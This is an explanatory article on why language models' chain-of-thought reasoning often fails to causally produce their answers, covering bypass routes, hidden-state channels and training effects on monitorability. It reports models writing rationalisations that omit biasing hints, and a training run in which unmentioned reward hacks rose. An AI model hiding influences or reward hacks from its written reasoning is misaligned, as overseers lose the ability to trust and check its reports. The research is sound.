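# Why the written reasoning steps of language models are hard to make causally faithful

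## What does it mean for a written reasoning step to cause an answer?

Many language models write out reasoning steps before they answer a question, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. Models that write one do better on multi-step problems in arithmetic, logic and planning. The text also looks like an explanation, and people use it as one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) looked at 1,000 recent papers that work with chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them treated the text as a way to interpret the model. That use assumes that the written steps helped to produce the answer. But a chain of thought can be correct in every line, and end in the right answer, even if its steps did not help to produce that answer.

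### How a model writes text

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short numbers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the standard design, the transformer. The network takes in all the tokens so far and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

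P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A forward pass is one run of the network, which produces one token. A model that writes forty tokens of reasoning and then a one-token answer makes forty-one forward passes, and the last one produces the answer.

In a forward pass, the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block adds information from other positions in the text to the vector, and a feed-forward block transforms the information already at that position and adds the result. The vector for a token at a particular layer is called a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's hidden state into a score for each vocabulary entry, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

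Attention matters most for questions of cause. A layer contains many attention heads working in parallel. At position i, a head computes a weight aᵢⱼ for every position j up to and including i, and adds up the hidden states xⱼ in proportion to those weights, after multiplying them by a learned matrix W:

head output at i = Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W, summed over all j ≤ i

The sum stops at i, so later text cannot influence earlier text. It also includes everything before i, so the heads can use the question at every step. When the model writes its answer, they can draw on any line of the working or on the question itself.

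*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval they can read the board and add one word, so anything they want to keep has to be written there. If Sₖ is the text after k passes and M is the network, then Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where ⊕ means "append". Models store hidden states from earlier passes to save time, but the network could recompute all of them from the tokens. A later pass can start from a number that an earlier pass worked out and wrote down, so the whole series can compute more than any single pass. In the analogy, though, the original problem also stays on the board, and a person who can solve it within ten seconds doesn't need the other words.

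### Reasons and causes in a simple sum

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to add three-digit numbers step by step. For 204 + 443, the core of the working is 204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 = 644, 644 + 3 = 647. Each of these calculations is one step in the chain of thought. The researchers chose this task because it is moderately difficult. The model may be able to find the sum without any working, so it is an open question whether the written steps affect its answer.

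A reasoning step justifies the next step if it gives a reason to believe it, and causes the next step if it helps to produce it. Kang and colleagues point out that when someone adds 204 + 597 on paper, each line normally does both. If the same person is asked to show their work for 4 + 7, they will probably recall 11 from memory and then write steps that lead there. Those steps justify 11 but had no part in producing it. Writing reasoning to support an answer already settled on is called post-hoc rationalisation. A model might do this for 204 + 443, and a reader would see the same steps whether or not the model had used them to work out the answer.

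Text can also cause an answer without meaning what a reader takes it to mean. Levy and colleagues imagine a procedure that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. The procedure adds ten to every value before writing it down, so it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It subtracts ten whenever it reads a value back, and correctly reports 42 at the end. If the same code were used to add 204 and 443, the written steps would be 614, 654 and 657, followed by the answer 647. Each step would be used to compute the next, and the last to compute the answer. Yet the text would be wrong as arithmetic, since 204 + 400 is not 614 and the answer contradicts the final step. This is a thought experiment and isn't evidence that models use such codes.

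### The arrows between question, steps and answer

A causal graph helps distinguish these possibilities. It has a node for each item and an arrow from one node to another wherever changing the first can change the second. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) provides convenient notation, with q for the question, s₁ to sₙ for the steps, and the answer as a function of the question and all the steps.

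For 204 + 443 there are five nodes: the question, three steps and the answer. Influence runs only forwards through the text, so ten arrows are possible. The arithmetic needs six of them. Three run from the question, which supplies 204 and 400 to the first step, 40 to the second and 3 to the third. Two more carry 604 from the first step to the second and 644 from the second to the third, and the last carries 647 from the third step to the answer. The calculation as written doesn't use the other four arrows, which run from the first step to the third and from the question, the first step and the second step to the answer. Kang and colleagues draw a finer graph of the same kind for 111 + 435, with a separate node for each occurrence of a number, seventeen in all.

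A bypass is any route by which the question determines the answer without passing through the content of the written steps. The most obvious example is the arrow from the question to the answer, but the arrow from the question to the third step can also provide one. That arrow is legitimate, because the third step needs the 3 from 443. But the network might also use it to compute 647 directly from 204 and 443 while writing the third step, and then copy 647 into the answer. The answer would then depend on the last number in the text, but the first two steps would have no effect on it. One therefore needs to know what information each arrow carries, as well as which arrows exist.

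Every step must therefore meet two conditions. Its content must affect the later steps that build on it, and it must affect the answer, either directly or through those later steps. The last step only has to affect the answer. Suppose an experimenter changes 604 to 704 and lets the model continue. If the model writes 704 + 40 = 744 and 744 + 3 = 747, then answers 747, the step meets both conditions. If the model writes the same lines but answers 647, the step has affected the later steps but not the answer. A step can also affect the answer without affecting the later steps. For example, an early remark that the sum must be about 650 might sway the answer without affecting the calculation in between.

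*FACT-E* (2026), a method for scoring chains of thought, similarly rates the links between steps separately from the link between the chain and the answer. However, both scores also reward correctness, which is a different property from causal influence, because a wrong step can cause a wrong answer just as fully as a right step can cause a right one.

A step is load-bearing if changing its content changes the answer or the later steps, and decorative if it reads as reasoning but changing it has almost no such effect. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* separates the two by adding small random offsets to the numbers in a step and averaging the effect on the model's prediction. It also distinguishes cases where the preceding steps are intact from cases where they have been altered too. This matters because whether a step is load-bearing can depend on the other steps. In the addition, for example, a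 model that reads an altered second step can work out 644 again if 604 is still on the page, so the alteration will seem not to matter.

### Direct and indirect effects

Changing 604 to 704 is an intervention, an experimental change to one part of a process with the rest held fixed, to see what follows. A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. Here, the mediator of interest is the reasoning text between the question and the answer. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the definitions needed to say how much of the effect goes through a mediator, and illustrates them with a medical example.

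A drug treats a disease but also causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug's total effect is the difference in recovery between patients who take it and patients who do not, with everyone free to take aspirin as usual. Its natural direct effect is the difference the drug makes when each patient takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Its natural indirect effect is the change in recovery due to aspirin alone, found by withholding the drug and giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it.

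For a language model, the question corresponds to the drug and the chain of thought to the aspirin. Kang and colleagues paired each sum with one that differs in a single digit. For example, they paired 204 + 443 with 204 + 243, whose working is 404, 444, 447. Swapping the working between the two sums gives four combinations of sum and working.

| Question | Working on the page | Answer if it comes only from the text | Answer if it comes only from the question |
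|---|---|---|---|
| 204 + 443 | 604, 644, 647 | 647 | 647 |
| 204 + 243 | 404, 444, 447 | 447 | 447 |
| 204 + 243 | 604, 644, 647 | 647 | 447 |
| 204 + 443 | 404, 444, 447 | 447 | 647 |

The two kinds of model behave identically in the top two rows, which are the only ones that occur in ordinary use, so reading their outputs can't tell them apart. Comparing the third row with the first isolates the direct effect of the question, because the question changes while the text stays the same. Comparing the fourth row with the first isolates the indirect effect. Real models can fall anywhere between the two columns, since an intervention may shift only some of the probability from one answer to the other.

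Pearl distinguishes the natural direct effect from the controlled direct effect, in which the experimenter sets the mediator to a chosen value. The two can differ. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when on a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero, because without the drug the patient would take no aspirin. If the experimenter fixes aspirin at a positive dose, however, the drug has an effect. Similarly, if the experimenter blanks out the working, the model may compute 647 directly from the question, even though it would have copied the last line if the working had been there. The blanked-out run therefore doesn't establish whether the model normally computes the answer directly, only that it can.

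Natural effects are hard to measure in patients because one would have to test the same person both with and without the drug. They are easier to measure in language models because an experimenter can run the same network on the same question as often as needed, with any text pasted in.

### Two properties with one name

One of the two things researchers mean by "faithfulness" is that the answer depends on the text. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a training method, defines a faithful process as one where the question influences the answer only through the chain of thought. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) splits the idea into three conditions. The text must determine the answer (sufficiency), it must contain all the information in the prompt that bears on the answer (completeness), and changing it must change the answer (necessity). The necessity condition is meant to catch rationalisation,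 where the text seems to settle the answer and correlates closely with it, but the model actually answers from the prompt.

The other property is accurate reporting, which means that the text describes the computation that took place. This is closer to what most people mean when they ask whether a model's explanation is honest. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between two processes, the movement of information through the hidden states and its gradual expression in the visible text.

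*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (nostalgebraist, 2024) argues that written reasoning can accurately report how a model reached its answer without influencing that answer, and that the reverse is also possible. Checking the report's accuracy would require knowing how the model reached its answer, which nobody can fully determine with current methods. Experimenters therefore test whether the answer depends on the text, though this is an imperfect substitute. Lanham and colleagues (2023), for example, corrupted the text and checked whether the answer changed.

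Written reasoning steps can accurately describe how a model got its answer without causing that answer. If a question is easy, the model may have worked out everything by the end of one forward pass, and the text and the answer are then separate outputs of that computation. Suppose the network computes 204 + 443 by adding 400, then 40, then 3 in successive layers, and afterwards writes down those steps. The text is accurate, but the answer will still be 647 if someone changes a number in the text.

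An answer can also depend on the written reasoning when that reasoning doesn't accurately report why the model chose the answer. For example, the model might write that the answer is A because of B, while its choice of words also encodes a hidden argument that the answer is A because of C. If the final answer relies on the hidden argument, it depends on the text, but for a reason no reader can see. The Catalan code is a similar but harmless case.

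nostalgebraist goes on to doubt that dependence is even desirable. Imagine that a machine seizes control of your voice, makes you declare that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then lets go just as you are about to name the main language of Paris. "French" is true, and by the test of dependence it is also the unfaithful reply. As a point about what such experiments measure, this seems right. A model that ignores a planted falsehood has not necessarily hidden anything. But it does not make dependence worthless, because people have different purposes in reading a chain of thought. Someone who only wants a correct answer should be glad that the model says "French". Someone who hopes to catch a bad decision by reading the steps that lead to it needs those steps to be the ones that lead to it. Barez and colleagues build this into their criteria: if one can negate an assertion in the reasoning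 and get the same answer, the assertion is irrelevant and should not count as a justification.

Causal faithfulness is a stricter condition that combines the two properties. A text is causally faithful when its steps produce the later steps and the answer in the way a reader would infer from the text. This excludes both the true record that has no effect on the answer and the code. In the shifted addition, changing 614 to 714 would change the answer from 647 to 747, so the step does affect the answer, but a reader who followed the altered text would expect 757. Kang and colleagues' view that causal reasoning is always faithful seems to conflict with nostalgebraist's, but they can hold it because they require this stricter kind of causation, in which each number in the text plays the role that the written calculation gives it.

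How much of the computation the text must include is a separate question. The line 204 + 400 = 604 leaves out how the network added 2 and 4, but nobody would call it unfaithful for that. Barez and colleagues require a text to disclose the relevant causes of the conclusion, but not to match the internal computation one to one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that any account in words has to compress a computation spread over many layers and positions, so an omission may show only that the account is incomplete.

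### A bias that the text never mentioned

Turpin and colleagues (2023) raised wide concern about this with an experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the prompt contained worked examples with the options rearranged so that the right choice always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter for the new question, even when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and that the written explanations never mentioned the ordering. Instead, the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sums up the work since then and describes reasoning models, which train on long chains of thought, as more faithful than other models but far from perfect.

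The experiment shows that the written reasoning is not an accurate report, because it leaves out a factor that moved the answer. It does not prove that the bias changed the answer without acting through the text. The text changed a great deal, since it had to support a different answer, so the bias may have changed the answer by changing the text. nostalgebraist's post first described the result roughly as a case where the answers changed and the text stayed about the same, but was later corrected.

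Zaman and Srivastava measured the two routes separately, using Pearl's definitions. They added a hint to each question, such as that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and kept the cases in which the model switched to that option without mentioning the hint in its text. To measure the direct effect, they combined the hinted question with the text from the unhinted run, and for the indirect effect, the unhinted question with the text from the hinted run. Under the professor hint, the indirect effect on the probability of the suggested answer differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. So text that never named the hint still carried part of its influence. But they used another language model to judge whether a text mentioned the hint, and it caught only 31% of the mentions that human annotators found, so some of the texts they kept probably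 did mention it.

The direct effect was generally larger when a metadata tag in the prompt gave the answer away. More of the hint's influence went through the text when the hint was subtler, with black squares marking the correct options in the examples.

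## Why can faithful steps not simply be written?

In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, hints affected the model's answer partly through the written reasoning and partly directly, without passing through it. Writing better steps can't remove the direct effect, because that effect depends on how the network produces an answer once the steps are written.

### A condition on the network

Write z for the question, x for the reasoning text and y for the answer. A language model produces the text first and the answer afterwards, so the probability of getting both is a product:

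p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) × p(y | z, x)

The factor p(x | z) covers the writing. The factor p(y | z, x) covers the answering, and it contains z as well as x because the question is still in front of the network when it answers. *CASE* defines a process as strictly faithful when z drops out of that factor:

p(y | z, x) = p(y | x)

Once the text is fixed, the question has no further effect on the answer. Statisticians call this conditional independence and write it Y ⊥ Z | X.

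The equality is a property of the function p(y | z, x), so good wording in x cannot guarantee it. It concerns what the model would answer if the same text appeared under a different question. For 204 + 443, a network that copies 647 from its working and one that adds the two numbers again can write the same lines. Their answers differ only when someone pastes those lines under another sum, so nothing in the lines themselves can explain the difference. Adding detail, checking the arithmetic or appending a sentence that says the answer follows from the steps changes x but leaves the function as it was. Some wordings may lead a particular network to rely on its text more than others do, but finding them requires experiments.

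The equality is also weaker than it looks, because it can hold when no step affects the answer. This happens if the answer depends on neither the question nor the text, or if the text opens with "We need to add 204 and 443" and the network adds the numbers from that copy of the question, skipping the steps. *CASE* therefore also requires that the text predict the answer and that different texts for the same question lead to different answers. These conditions still treat the text as one block, so they don't establish that the first step affects the second.

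### Three routes from question to answer

The question can influence the answer by three routes. The first is the one a reader has in mind, where the question shapes the words of the reasoning text and the answer depends on those words. The second is direct attention, where the model's attention heads attend to the question's tokens while it is answering. The third is through the hidden states at the positions of the reasoning text, which may hold more information than the words there convey.

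A model can sometimes answer by attending directly to the question, without relying on its written reasoning. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) tested a model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and measured close to zero influence of the written reasoning on the answer for almost every question. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the written reasoning tended to matter more when the arithmetic was longer.

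The hidden-state route is less obvious. When the network processes the token 604 in the working, it builds a vector at that position from everything before it, including 204 and 443. The vector may encode the final sum, 647, as well as the token 604. A later pass that attends to this position can then pick up 647, even though the written text there shows only 604. The network could recompute the same vector from the question and the reasoning text together, but not from the reasoning text alone.

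A model's hidden states have room for much more information than the text it writes. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 entries carries at most 17 bits, while the hidden state at one position and one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, has 3,584 numbers. *KV-PRM* (2026) shows, under an assumption about how networks represent features, that the states a model stores during generation can hold at least on the order of d / log |V| times as much information per position as the text, where d is the dimension of the vectors and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. A model need not use this capacity.

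In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do. They trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. The software then deletes the block from memory. The model computes the summary's states while it can still attend to the block, and keeps those states after the block is deleted. For comparison, the researchers kept the summaries' wording but recomputed the states with the blocks hidden. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 66.1% to 50.8% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Part of the drop may have occurred because the recomputed states differ from those the model was trained with, which were richer.

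A second experiment avoids that difficulty, though it shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into a block and trained a probe, a small classifier, to read the digits from the states of the summary that followed, whose words had nothing to do with the passcode. The probe got 60–70% of the digits right, against 10% for guessing. It got 23–27% right from the next summary, which the model wrote after the block was gone, and did no better than chance on the summary before the block.

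In these experiments the hidden information came from earlier reasoning. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) found that information from a prompt can travel the same way. Its models attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. After a secret code's own entries had dropped out of the window, the models could still retrieve the code from the retained states of later tokens. The result doesn't show how much of the prompt survives in this form, or how reliably a model will use it.

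Blocking attention from the answer to the question therefore closes only the direct route. *CASE*, which combines such a block with special training, counts whatever the remaining states carry as part of the path through the text. That is defensible for a structural definition, but a reader sees only the words, and information that reaches the answer without them bypasses the content of the steps. Closing both routes requires removing the question and having the network process the text again without it. *CASE* found that its models then did worse, both in accuracy and on its tests of faithfulness, which suggests that the states carried something that the words did not.

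### Four causal structures

A model could have all these routes available and hardly use some of them. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested which routes mattered for four models on six arithmetic and logic tasks. In one test, they kept the instruction fixed and replaced the model's reasoning with a correct version, where the dataset had one, or with a version containing wrong numbers or negated statements. In the other, they kept the reasoning fixed and reworded the instruction or added a remark recommending a wrong answer. Each test could either change the answers significantly or not, which gives four possible causal structures.

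| Structure | What influences the answer | Effect of changing the text | Effect of changing the instruction | Model–task pairs (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Text only | Answer changes | None | 4 |
| Common cause | Instruction only | None | Answer changes | 5 |
| Full connection | Both | Answer changes | Answer changes | 10 |
| Isolation | Neither | None | None | 5 |

Only a causal chain, in which the instruction produces the reasoning text and the text produces the answer, meets the strict definition of faithfulness. If the instruction is instead a common cause, it produces the text and the answer separately, as in post-hoc rationalisation. A model that works this way will probably sometimes write reasoning that disagrees with its answer.

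GPT-3.5-turbo showed this pattern when adding six- and nine-digit numbers. It got 78.2% of the sums right with its own working, 76.8% with flawless working and 76.4% with corrupted working. When Bao and colleagues kept the flawless working but added a remark recommending a wrong sum, accuracy fell to 19.8%, which shows directly that correct steps do not guarantee a correct answer. Even without such interventions, about 65% of the model's incorrect workings led to correct sums, as did 74% of GPT-4's.

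On GSM8K word problems, the same GPT-3.5-turbo behaved like a causal chain. Correct reasoning raised its accuracy from 74.2% to 100%, corrupted reasoning lowered it to 1.8%, and the misleading remark made no significant difference. Multiplication fell in between. Correct reasoning raised accuracy only from 45.4% to 63.8%, so something other than the written reasoning was still influencing the answers.

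The table's categories are rougher than they look because they depend on statistical significance and the datasets differ in size. On FOLIO, a set of 204 logic problems, the misleading remark lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy by 2.5 points, which didn't count as an effect, while a drop of 1.7 points on ProofWriter, which has 600 problems, did. Bao and colleagues also varied only the instruction around the question, not the facts in it, so they acknowledge that "isolation" may include models that worked out the answer directly from the question.

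Larger models were not reliably closer to the ideal. GPT-4's average accuracy was about 41% higher than GPT-3.5-turbo's in relative terms, yet each model had a causal chain in two of the six tasks. Worked examples in the prompt helped somewhat. Including two of them raised the average effect of the text on GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 0.208 to 0.251 and lowered that of the instruction from 0.122 to 0.059. In Mistral-7B, fine-tuning on instructions followed by training on preferences lowered the text's effect from 0.204 to 0.138. The two tests remain useful, but the counts describe an earlier generation of models, since all of these date from 2023, before developers began training models specifically to produce long chains of thought.

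### How a change fades along a chain

An effect of the text as a whole doesn't tell us how much an early step matters. A made-up example shows how quickly its influence could fade. Take five steps in a row, so that five links lead from step 1 to the answer, and suppose that each link passes on a change with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A change to step 1 then reaches the answer with probability

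0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Now suppose that the answer also bypasses the text 70% of the time. The change gets through only in the remaining 30%:

0.59 × 0.3 ≈ 0.18

If an experimenter changes step 1 and the answer changes 18% of the time, they can't tell from that number alone why the rate is low. Five weaker links that each pass on a change about 71% of the time would give the same result without a bypass. Changing the last step would distinguish the two cases, because only one link then lies between the change and the answer. The answer should change 27% of the time with the bypass and 71% of the time with the weaker links.

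In real text, every step can draw on all the earlier ones, so sixteen paths lead from step 1 to the answer instead of one. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) estimated how much models use the additional paths. For each step, they had a strong language model pick out the smallest set of earlier steps that step follows from. They then compared how the model under study predicts the step from that set alone with how it predicts the step from everything written before it.

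When Qwen3-30B wrote a new reasoning step, between 18% and 26% of the step's dependence on earlier text was on text outside the steps that logically support it. For the final answer, the share was only 3–5%. It rose to 5–8% when the researchers privately gave the model the answer and told it not to mention this, so the measure picks up some hidden influence. But the model can see the question in all these predictions, and the figures describe how the parts of the text depend on one another. So a low share for the final answer is compatible with a large direct effect of the question.

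Parallel paths can make a change either more or less likely to reach the answer. A change in step 1 may affect step 4 directly, even if step 3 doesn't reflect it. But if the change is in step 4, the model can still use steps 1 to 3, which are intact. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* found signs of this in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers altered one step, cut the text off there and let the model continue. An alteration a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for one three-quarters of the way through. In a simple chain, where each step depends only on the one before it, the later alteration should lead to more wrong answers because it has fewer steps to pass through.

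The links are not independent either. A model that detects an error at one step would probably have detected it at the next. An average bypass of 70% might also mean that the model's answers don't depend on its text for seven questions in ten and depend on it completely for the other three, in which case 0.18 would not describe any of the ten questions.

### Correcting errors and depending on steps

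If every change in one reasoning step carried through to the next, every step would affect the answer, but so would every mistake. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 5% of its steps. If it follows every mistake, it gets a five-step problem right 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. If it repairs four out of five mistakes, the error rate per step drops to 1% and it gets the problem right 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% of the time. But when an experimenter plants an error in the more accurate model's steps, the error will change the answer only one time in five, so the steps will look as if they have little effect on the answer.

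To repair a mistake, the network also needs information from the question or another step, because nothing in 704 + 40 = 744 shows that 704 should have been 604. If the mistake stays in the text and the model uses the question to answer correctly, then p(y | z, x) differs from p(y | x), and the process is unfaithful by the strict definition. The conflict is milder if the model writes the correction down, for example "wait, 204 + 400 is 604". The answer can then follow from the text as a whole, and the altered step has visibly changed what came after it, but a test that checks only the final answer will still record no effect.

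Models seem to use their written steps in some cases and bypass them in others. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, after one step was altered, Gemma-2-9B carried the error through to its answer in 27.8% of about 21,000 continuations. It explicitly corrected the error in 26.9% and continued as if nothing had happened, called silent bypass, in 45.3%. The split between the last two figures is uncertain because another language model sorted the continuations. Depending on its instructions, that model classed anywhere from 4% to 89% of the continuations without a propagated error as silent bypass.

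A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, trained on long reasoning texts, followed planted errors less often than Gemma did. It followed them in 16.8% of cases on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 40.9% for Gemma, and in 2.7% compared with 22.3% on a set of knowledge questions. The paper attributes this to a habit of self-checking, which is plausible. If so, a low rate could mean either that a model uses its written reasoning carefully or that it ignores the text.

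The possibility of repair also affects what it means for a step to be necessary. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's necessity as the probability that replacing the step and regenerating everything after it makes a correct answer wrong. Pruning with a version of this measure shortened Qwen-2.5-72B's reasoning texts on GSM8K from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.0%. On AIME problems, the average fell only from 12.5 steps to 12.3.

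The procedure uses the known correct answer, so the gain in accuracy proves little. The pruning does suggest that most steps on easy problems are dispensable, but the model may still have relied on them in the original run.

### Making the text the only source

Removing the question before the model answers would enforce the strict equality, but *CASE* points out a danger in training a model under this constraint from the start. The training data specify the right answer but not the right text, since many texts are valid, and a text that simply reveals the answer satisfies the constraint. For 204 + 443, the model could write just "647". The answer would then depend entirely on the text, but the network would have done the whole calculation before writing it. The shortcut would have moved from p(y | z, x) into p(x | z), so a test of the link between text and answer wouldn't detect it.

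This need not happen in practice. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained models to answer from the text alone. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 19.6% to 57.1%, and across tasks it averaged only about 3–4 points below that of a variant that could still see the question. Corrupting the text also lowered the probability of the answer more than it did in comparable models with access to the question, so the words did carry information. Viteri and colleagues attribute the text's readability to a penalty for departing from the original model's way of writing and to the tendencies of the training method. Neither guarantees that each step contributes to the next.

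### Whether key factors are enough

The opposite approach is to leave all the routes open and require the text to report everything that influenced the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that this would amount to transcribing the entire forward pass. In Gemma-2-9B, the hidden states at a single position come to about 150,000 numbers across 42 layers. Generating each token of the transcript would also require another forward pass, which would add more influences to report.

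One could object that a complete report is unnecessary, since Barez and colleagues' criteria already require only the relevant causes. Bürger and colleagues adopt a similar standard, under which a text must state the key factors that influenced the answer. This standard is reasonable and much more achievable than a complete report. Bürger and colleagues then tested whether models meet it when they need the reasoning text to reach the answer.

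Their main measure compares runs with and without a given fact in the prompt. Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis in 50% of runs when the prompt includes the patient's sex, and in 40% when it does not. On the assumption that the model can reach the diagnosis without the influence of sex no more than 40% of the time, sex must have influenced at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%. In general the lower bound is

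R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the rate without it. If the text cites the fact as a reason less often than R, it is leaving out influences. Bürger and colleagues counted only facts that shifted the rate by more than 8 percentage points. They treated the text as necessary when the model would have given the answer with a probability below 1% without it.

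On a thyroid diagnosis task, a patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers in such cases, and a field in the record called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason.

Direct attention to the prompt explains little of this. Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without the fact and found where its answer settled. They then inserted the fact into the prompt while holding the reasoning and its hidden states fixed. The direct effect was only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must have come from changes to the words, or to the states behind them, while the model was writing. As with Zaman and Srivastava's hints, a factor can act through the text without being mentioned in it, and here the text was also necessary for the answer.

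A defender of the looser standard could reply that a shift of ten percentage points doesn't make something a key factor. Bürger and colleagues concede that the notion is vague and that nobody can yet observe key factors directly. A model could also get a perfect score on their test by listing every fact in the record as influential, which wouldn't be helpful. What counts as key depends partly on the reader. A doctor who wants the right diagnosis may not care about a small effect of the patient's sex, but someone checking for unequal treatment would.

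## How does training separate the text from the computation?

A transformer can get from a question to an answer by several routes. How much it uses each one depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train a reasoning model in stages, and each stage rewards something the model can achieve whether or not its answers depend on its written steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In preference training, it learns to write responses that people rate highly. In reinforcement learning on final answers, it practises on problems whose answers a program can check.

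### Predicting human text

During pretraining, the network reads a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to the token that comes next. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is the average of −ln P(next token). Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25.

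Much human writing gives reasons for a conclusion the writer had already reached. A textbook author who knows that 204 + 443 is 647 writes out the working for students, and a published proof leaves out the failed attempts. A model that imitates such passages learns to write steps that fit a conclusion, and it can do so even when it reached the conclusion first. This would explain why models rationalise, but it is a conjecture. Testing it would require training otherwise identical models with and without such passages and comparing how much their answers depend on their steps.

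There is better evidence that pretraining helps models do without written steps. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning with no chain of thought. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and this ability.

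One likely reason training separates the text from the computation is that the training data contain many answers without the steps that lead to them. If a page has only "204 + 443 = 647", the network can predict 647 reliably only by computing or recalling the sum in a single forward pass. Training to reduce loss therefore favours networks that can do more in one pass.

Wang and colleagues say that changes to the architecture can have the same effect. draganover gives the example of looped transformers, which run the hidden states through the same layers several times before producing a token, so the extra computation does not appear in the text. draganover also cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer.

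Better pretraining raises question-only accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly with no reasoning text, so the model can bypass its written steps on more questions. This doesn't prove that the model does bypass steps it has written, because question-only accuracy measures only what the network can do when the steps are missing.

### Rewarding steps that read well

In preference training, raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which one they will choose. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

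P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Developers train a reward model on raters' choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to write responses that get high scores from it. The raters' choices and the reward model's scores depend only on the text, so two models that write the same response get the same score, even if only one of them used the written working to reach its answer. If raters prefer confident, orderly working, training makes the working more confident and orderly without necessarily making it more useful to the network.

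How much this weakens the link between text and answer is uncertain. Bao and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's answers depended less on the text after instruction tuning and preference training. This fits the argument but doesn't show which of the two kinds of training was responsible.

Some developers score the reasoning text itself. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of how developers train open models, describes one developer that trained the chain of thought heavily against a reward model. The reward model gave longer reasoning higher scores, so the language model learned to write more, and the developer had to keep recalibrating the scores.

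This kind of pressure can also teach a model to leave things out. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small experimental run in which the share of reward hacks (exploits of flaws in the scoring) that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Smaller amounts of pressure may do no visible harm. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning text of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning and found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would cause one.

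Developers train the same network to write both the reasoning and the graded answer, so habits learned for one may spread to the other even if developers never grade the reasoning text. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists both this spread and rewards that fail to capture what the developer wanted among the reasons for concern.

### Rewarding the final answer

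In reinforcement learning on final answers, the model makes many attempts at each problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Llama Nemotron's developers, for instance, rewarded accuracy and correct formatting at this stage, according to *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*. Let r(y) be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the notation used earlier, with z for the question, x for the text and y for the answer, training increases the expected reward:

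J(z) = Σ p(x | z) p(y | z, x) r(y), summed over all texts x and answers y

The written reasoning affects the probabilities of the possible answers, but the reward depends only on the final answer. A right answer earns the same reward whether the model reached it through the written reasoning or without relying on that text.

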